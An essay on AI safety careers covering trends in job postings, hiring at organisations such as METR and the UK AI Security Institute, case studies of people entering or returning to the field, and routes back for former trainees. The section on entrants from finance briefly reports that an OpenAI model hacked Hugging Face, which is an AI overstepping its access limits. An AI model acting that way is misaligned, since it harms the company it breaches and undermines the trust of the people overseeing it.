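The number of AI-related jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board increased throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025). Someone who stopped looking for an AI safety job in 2024 may therefore have done so just before hiring picked up.

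Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers safety and security vacancies on the same job board from March 2023 to March 2026. AI companies posted 645 of them, 53 nonprofits posted 440, and the UK's AI Security Institute posted 215. Almost half of the AI companies' vacancies called for information security skills, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. The nonprofits' vacancies most often called for research (47%), followed by policy (30%) and outreach (21%). The data miss jobs that employers filled without advertising, which probably include many senior ones.

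These numbers are encouraging for people who left to become software or security engineers, since they have been practising the skills AI companies most often ask for. People who became managers may also have good prospects. Of the 349 leadership posts Zurek counted, 52% called for management skills and only 9% for research skills. The job board tags only the main skills for each post, so some of these employers may still expect a director to understand the research.

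The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has grown quickly. It once reported over 30 technical staff and now reports more than 100. Both figures are undated, but a 2025 estimate of 50 falls between them. The institute took on a national security remit in early 2025, and that July it began recruiting experts on AI-assisted cybercrime, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). It was still hiring in September 2026, when applications closed for *Misuse Red Team*, a post for a research engineer or scientist.

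METR has found it harder to expand. It had about 31 technical staff in 2025 and a total of 35 people in August 2026, despite offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says METR can raise the money to grow many times larger but is short of people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, gives these details.

The people METR did hire were mostly well established. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists its recruits between March and June as researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer, the founder of a nonprofit, and some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, who moved into full-time jobs. This is consistent with job adverts at eight safety organisations in June 2026, where nearly half the roles had senior titles.

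New employers are also appearing. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, has formed an alignment team with hubs in China and the US and is recruiting ten researchers, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026). Geoffrey Irving says in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving the AI Security Institute to start a nonprofit alignment organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area.

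Some of the most impressive growth figures have little to do with the jobs a former trainee would want. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91% in twelve months (InternetUA, *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, 2026), but the examples include analysts who enforce child-protection rules and strategists who write policies for family products. Safety teams at the leading AI companies are still small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

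### A return after twelve years

The engineer who came back in 2017 told their story in a comment on Möhn's essay about leaving, to encourage him to keep open the possibility of returning. They first read about advanced AI in the late 1990s and joined an early mailing list on the subject some years later. By 2004 or 2005 they had decided they weren't cut out for alignment research, and mostly gave up on contributing. They got married and began a PhD, but kept reading the field's blogs and following its organisations.

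In 2011 the commenter left their PhD, partly because their family needed more income, and became a software engineer at a start-up. Being good at a job, and getting better at it, gave them confidence they had lacked. For several years they thought their best chance of helping was to earn a lot of money and fund other people. After a period of hard thinking and writing in 2017, they noticed they might have something to offer on questions that seemed neglected.

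They call their alignment research a hobby "in some sense", because it is unpaid and they do it alongside a full-time job. Judged by occupation, they still count as having left. But they have returned to the research, because after a gap of about twelve years they are again producing work that others can use.

The case shows that interest can survive a long absence, and that a secure job elsewhere can make someone more willing to try again. It tells us very little about today's hiring market, because almost nobody could earn a living from AI safety in 2005 and the commenter didn't need to be hired to return.

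### Moves that were not returns

Lawrence Chan left METR, then called ARC Evals, in 2023 and rejoined it in August 2024, but he never left AI safety. In between, he worked on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and organised a workshop on it at a major machine-learning conference. He also helped finish several papers, some for METR, and stayed involved with the Long-Term Future Fund.

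Chan now thinks leaving was a mistake, although it made sense given what he knew then. Some of his research ideas turned out to be weaker than he had thought. The workshop was so popular that fire regulations kept people out of the room, but he isn't sure how much it did for safety. He had also underestimated METR's resources and how much he could do there, and he would advise his earlier self to make better use of his position.

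Jeff Kaufman stopped earning to give in 2022, but he left to work on detecting pandemics and had never trained for AI safety. 80,000 Hours notes that he and his wife now expect to do most of their good through their work, though they still donate. His move shows that a long-term donor can switch to direct work, but it isn't evidence of whether safety employers take back people who left.

### First entries from finance

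A quantitative trader with two years' experience took a sabbatical in summer 2026 to do the MATS fellowship. They expected to go back to trading for most of the programme, but then learned that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trader had been relying on companies and governments to respond sensibly to risks, and the incident made them much less confident of that. They left the trading firm to work on AI safety.

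The trader had known about the risks for some time, and used to tell colleagues that they might feel obliged to act if the danger became serious. One colleague replied that it could be too late to help by the time the danger was clear. The incident might not have been enough without the fellowship, which had already shown the trader what safety work involved and where it was short of people.

In an essay addressed to others in competitive industries, the trader disputes a common reason for staying there, that one more person can make only a thousandth of the difference if thousands already work on AI risk. The trader argues that individual contributions don't have to add up to the group's total. If a project needs both a manager and an engineer and would fail without either, each of them makes the whole difference, but if two equally good engineers apply for one job, neither makes much difference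 because the other could do it just as well.

That reasoning is correct, but it supports entering the field only for people who would fill a real gap. The trader agrees that getting a place through a competitive application isn't automatically valuable, and thinks people who have built things should consider founding organisations. But the trader tentatively estimates that about 400 attempts a year produce 20 to 40 somewhat successful organisations, or 5 to 10%.

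The trader also knows of several very capable people who have moved into AI safety and nobody who has left it. This is poor evidence that few people leave, because the trader is unlikely to meet those who have left at MATS.

Cameron Holmes moved more slowly. He had spent over a decade building software in the finance sector and led a team of product managers. He had been donating to global health charities since about 2015 and became interested in AI safety after the pandemic began. For 18 months he studied and applied for jobs while working full-time and raising two daughters. He made ten applications without getting an interview.

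In January 2025 MATS hired Holmes in London as a research manager, a job that combines project management with coaching and supervising researchers. He had taken advice from 80,000 Hours, gone to conferences and completed a technical project on a BlueDot course. Just before leaving his old job, he had also helped run an internship programme there, which was similar to what MATS needed. He took a substantial pay cut but has more free time, because the safety work he used to do in the evenings is now part of his job.

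### Why returns are hard to find

No published account appears to describe a trainee who finished a fellowship, took an unrelated job and was then hired by a safety organisation during the expansion of 2025 and 2026. The closest case is the French organiser who started looking for a safety job again after burning out, but the organiser had taken a break from work, not another job, and the outcome of the search is not public.

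A fair number of people could have returned despite this silence. MATS had 446 fellows by early 2026. If one in ten of them is in unrelated work, that is about 45 people. If a fifth of those came back each year and one returner in ten wrote about it publicly, there would be nine returns and about one published account a year. The return and publication rates are invented, but even generous rates would result in very few accounts. Many of these fellows also left recently and have had little time to come back.

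Employers don't identify people who have returned either. METR described its new operations chief as experienced, but that description doesn't show whether the person once took a safety course, spent ten years in business and came back. Recruiters' records are also incomplete. 80,000 Hours reported in a job advert that about half of the people eventually hired through its headhunting searches were never in its database. Some of them could be former trainees, but the advert gives no information about where they came from.

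People who succeed are more likely to write about it. Holmes's story was published to encourage other parents considering a career change, and the trader was trying to recruit former colleagues and people like them. Someone who spent a year trying to return and failed has less to offer such readers and may not want future employers to see the account. One career changer told interviewers that they held back criticism because the organisations that had assessed them also gave references and knew other employers.

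### What the moves had in common

Of the five cases compared in the table, only the commenter had left alignment work and resumed it, so the others show what helps people enter the field or move within it.

| Person | Earlier safety work | Previous work | Connection to the new field | Trial before the move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter | Early mailing lists | Software engineering | Kept reading its blogs | Wrote about their own ideas | Unpaid alignment work from 2017 |
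| Chan | METR | Interpretability research | Wrote papers with METR | Had already worked there | Rejoined METR in 2024 |
| Kaufman | None | Software engineering at Google | Effective altruism | None described | Pandemic detection from 2022 |
| Trader | None | Quantitative trading | MATS | Fellowship on sabbatical | Left trading in 2026 |
| Holmes | None | Product management in finance | Meetups, conferences and advisers | Part-time course and project | Joined MATS in 2025 |

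All five had some connection to the people or ideas of the field they entered. This doesn't prove that such connections cause people to return, because people who intend to come back have more reason to keep in touch. Möhn also stayed in touch but chose an ordinary software job.

The commenter could work unpaid because of a software salary. Before Holmes applied, he and his wife agreed on the minimum income their family needed, so he knew how large a pay cut he could take. The trader argues that people with savings can take more risk than most newcomers. None of these accounts gives a savings figure, so they don't show how many months of living costs a returner needs to have saved.

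A trial is fairly cheap for someone whose employer will keep their job open. Ten weeks on a MATS stipend would cost an engineer earning $150,000 about $17,000 in lost pay, and someone earning $400,000 in trading about $65,000, before tax and without counting free housing and meals. The trader suggests first spending about 30 hours learning about the risks and 60 on a small project, then six to twelve months on a more serious attempt.

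The trader thinks most people could get their old job or a similar one back after such an attempt. That is plausible for an experienced trader who left on good terms, but much less so for a junior software engineer in the current job market. A formal sabbatical is therefore more valuable to the engineer, who nonetheless has less pay to lose.

Having skills that were in demand seems to have helped Holmes most. MATS wanted someone to manage researchers, and he had managed people for years. But he also made ten unsuccessful applications, so the experience alone wasn't enough, at least until he found the right kind of job.

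### What still gets in the way

Low pay is less of a barrier than it used to be. METR's top salary is comparable to what traders earn, and OpenAI offers up to $325,000 for a data scientist working on safety. Outside technical work, 80,000 Hours advertised a job in London managing its database of candidates at £112,000 to £130,000. Alex, the London trader who earns to give, expected in 2024 to need between about £56,000 and £112,000 to take a direct job, so this salary would have been enough even at the top of his range. But the best-paid jobs go to senior people, and someone returning as a junior researcher could still face a large pay cut.

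Holmes ruled out short-term and grant-funded work because his family needed stability. People returning after an absence usually prove themselves through fellowships, so a parent who can't take one may have to build up evidence of their ability in the evenings for a year or more, as Holmes did.

Competition from newer trainees has increased sharply. Applications to MATS rose roughly twenty-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If a workforce of 1,100 keeps growing at 40% a year, it will add about 440 jobs in a year, or 800 if the workforce is nearer 2,000, while between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish fellowships in 2026. Employers also replace staff who leave, and some fellows complete several programmes, but newcomers still far outnumber new posts.

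Returners are better off not competing on recent fellowship experience. Employers want people who need little supervision, and someone who has led projects at a bank can make a better case for that than a recent graduate can. However, MATS Research found that headcount limits prevented some larger organisations from hiring even when they had enough supervisors, and more experience doesn't help a candidate there.

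AI companies fill many implementation jobs internally, so outsiders have a better chance in safety research if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models. A former fellow who spent three years testing models at a software company could have that expertise, while one who built payment systems would probably also need a recent project.

Returners already know the field, which gives them an advantage over other experienced outsiders. In interviews about hiring, five people on the employers' side described questions that rewarded candidates for having attended the right events, joined recognised programmes or learned the vocabulary. A public health professional with more than 20 years' experience was told several times that former government staff are too rigid for AI safety. Such screening is a poor way to find good managers, but it favours a former AI safety trainee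 over an outsider with the same professional experience.

The advantage should be greatest in senior operations jobs. Organisations often have to choose between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced people who know little about it. A fellow who left and ran operations elsewhere for five years could offer both experience and commitment to AI safety.

### Routes back

Contract work lets a returner keep another source of income while an employer sees what they can do. It can also lead to a permanent job, as it has for METR contractors who became full-time staff. An infrastructure engineer could offer a safety organisation a few weeks' work between jobs, or part-time work if their employment contract allows it. Chan's case suggests that former employers and mentors are sensible people to ask first, since METR already knew his work and he had continued to write papers with the organisation.

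Several paid programmes now cater for experienced people. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists the Anthropic Residency, which lasts six weeks to six months and is for established technical leaders. It also lists M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. Both grew out of the Generator Residency. These programmes are new, and nobody has published how many participants find permanent jobs afterwards.

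Most programmes recruit only once or twice a year, and by October 2026 many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed. Nearly all programmes accept expressions of interest between rounds, so a person planning a sabbatical should register before asking their employer for dates.

Independent auditing could become another route back into AI safety. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A stricter bill in Massachusetts would add independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many expect.

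Former trainees who went into finance may be well placed for this work. Someone who has spent several years checking a bank's risk models already knows how to question a company's evidence and write up what is missing, and their safety training gives them some of the technical background. The number of jobs will depend on whether Massachusetts and other states pass strict laws, so it would be unwise to resign for one yet.
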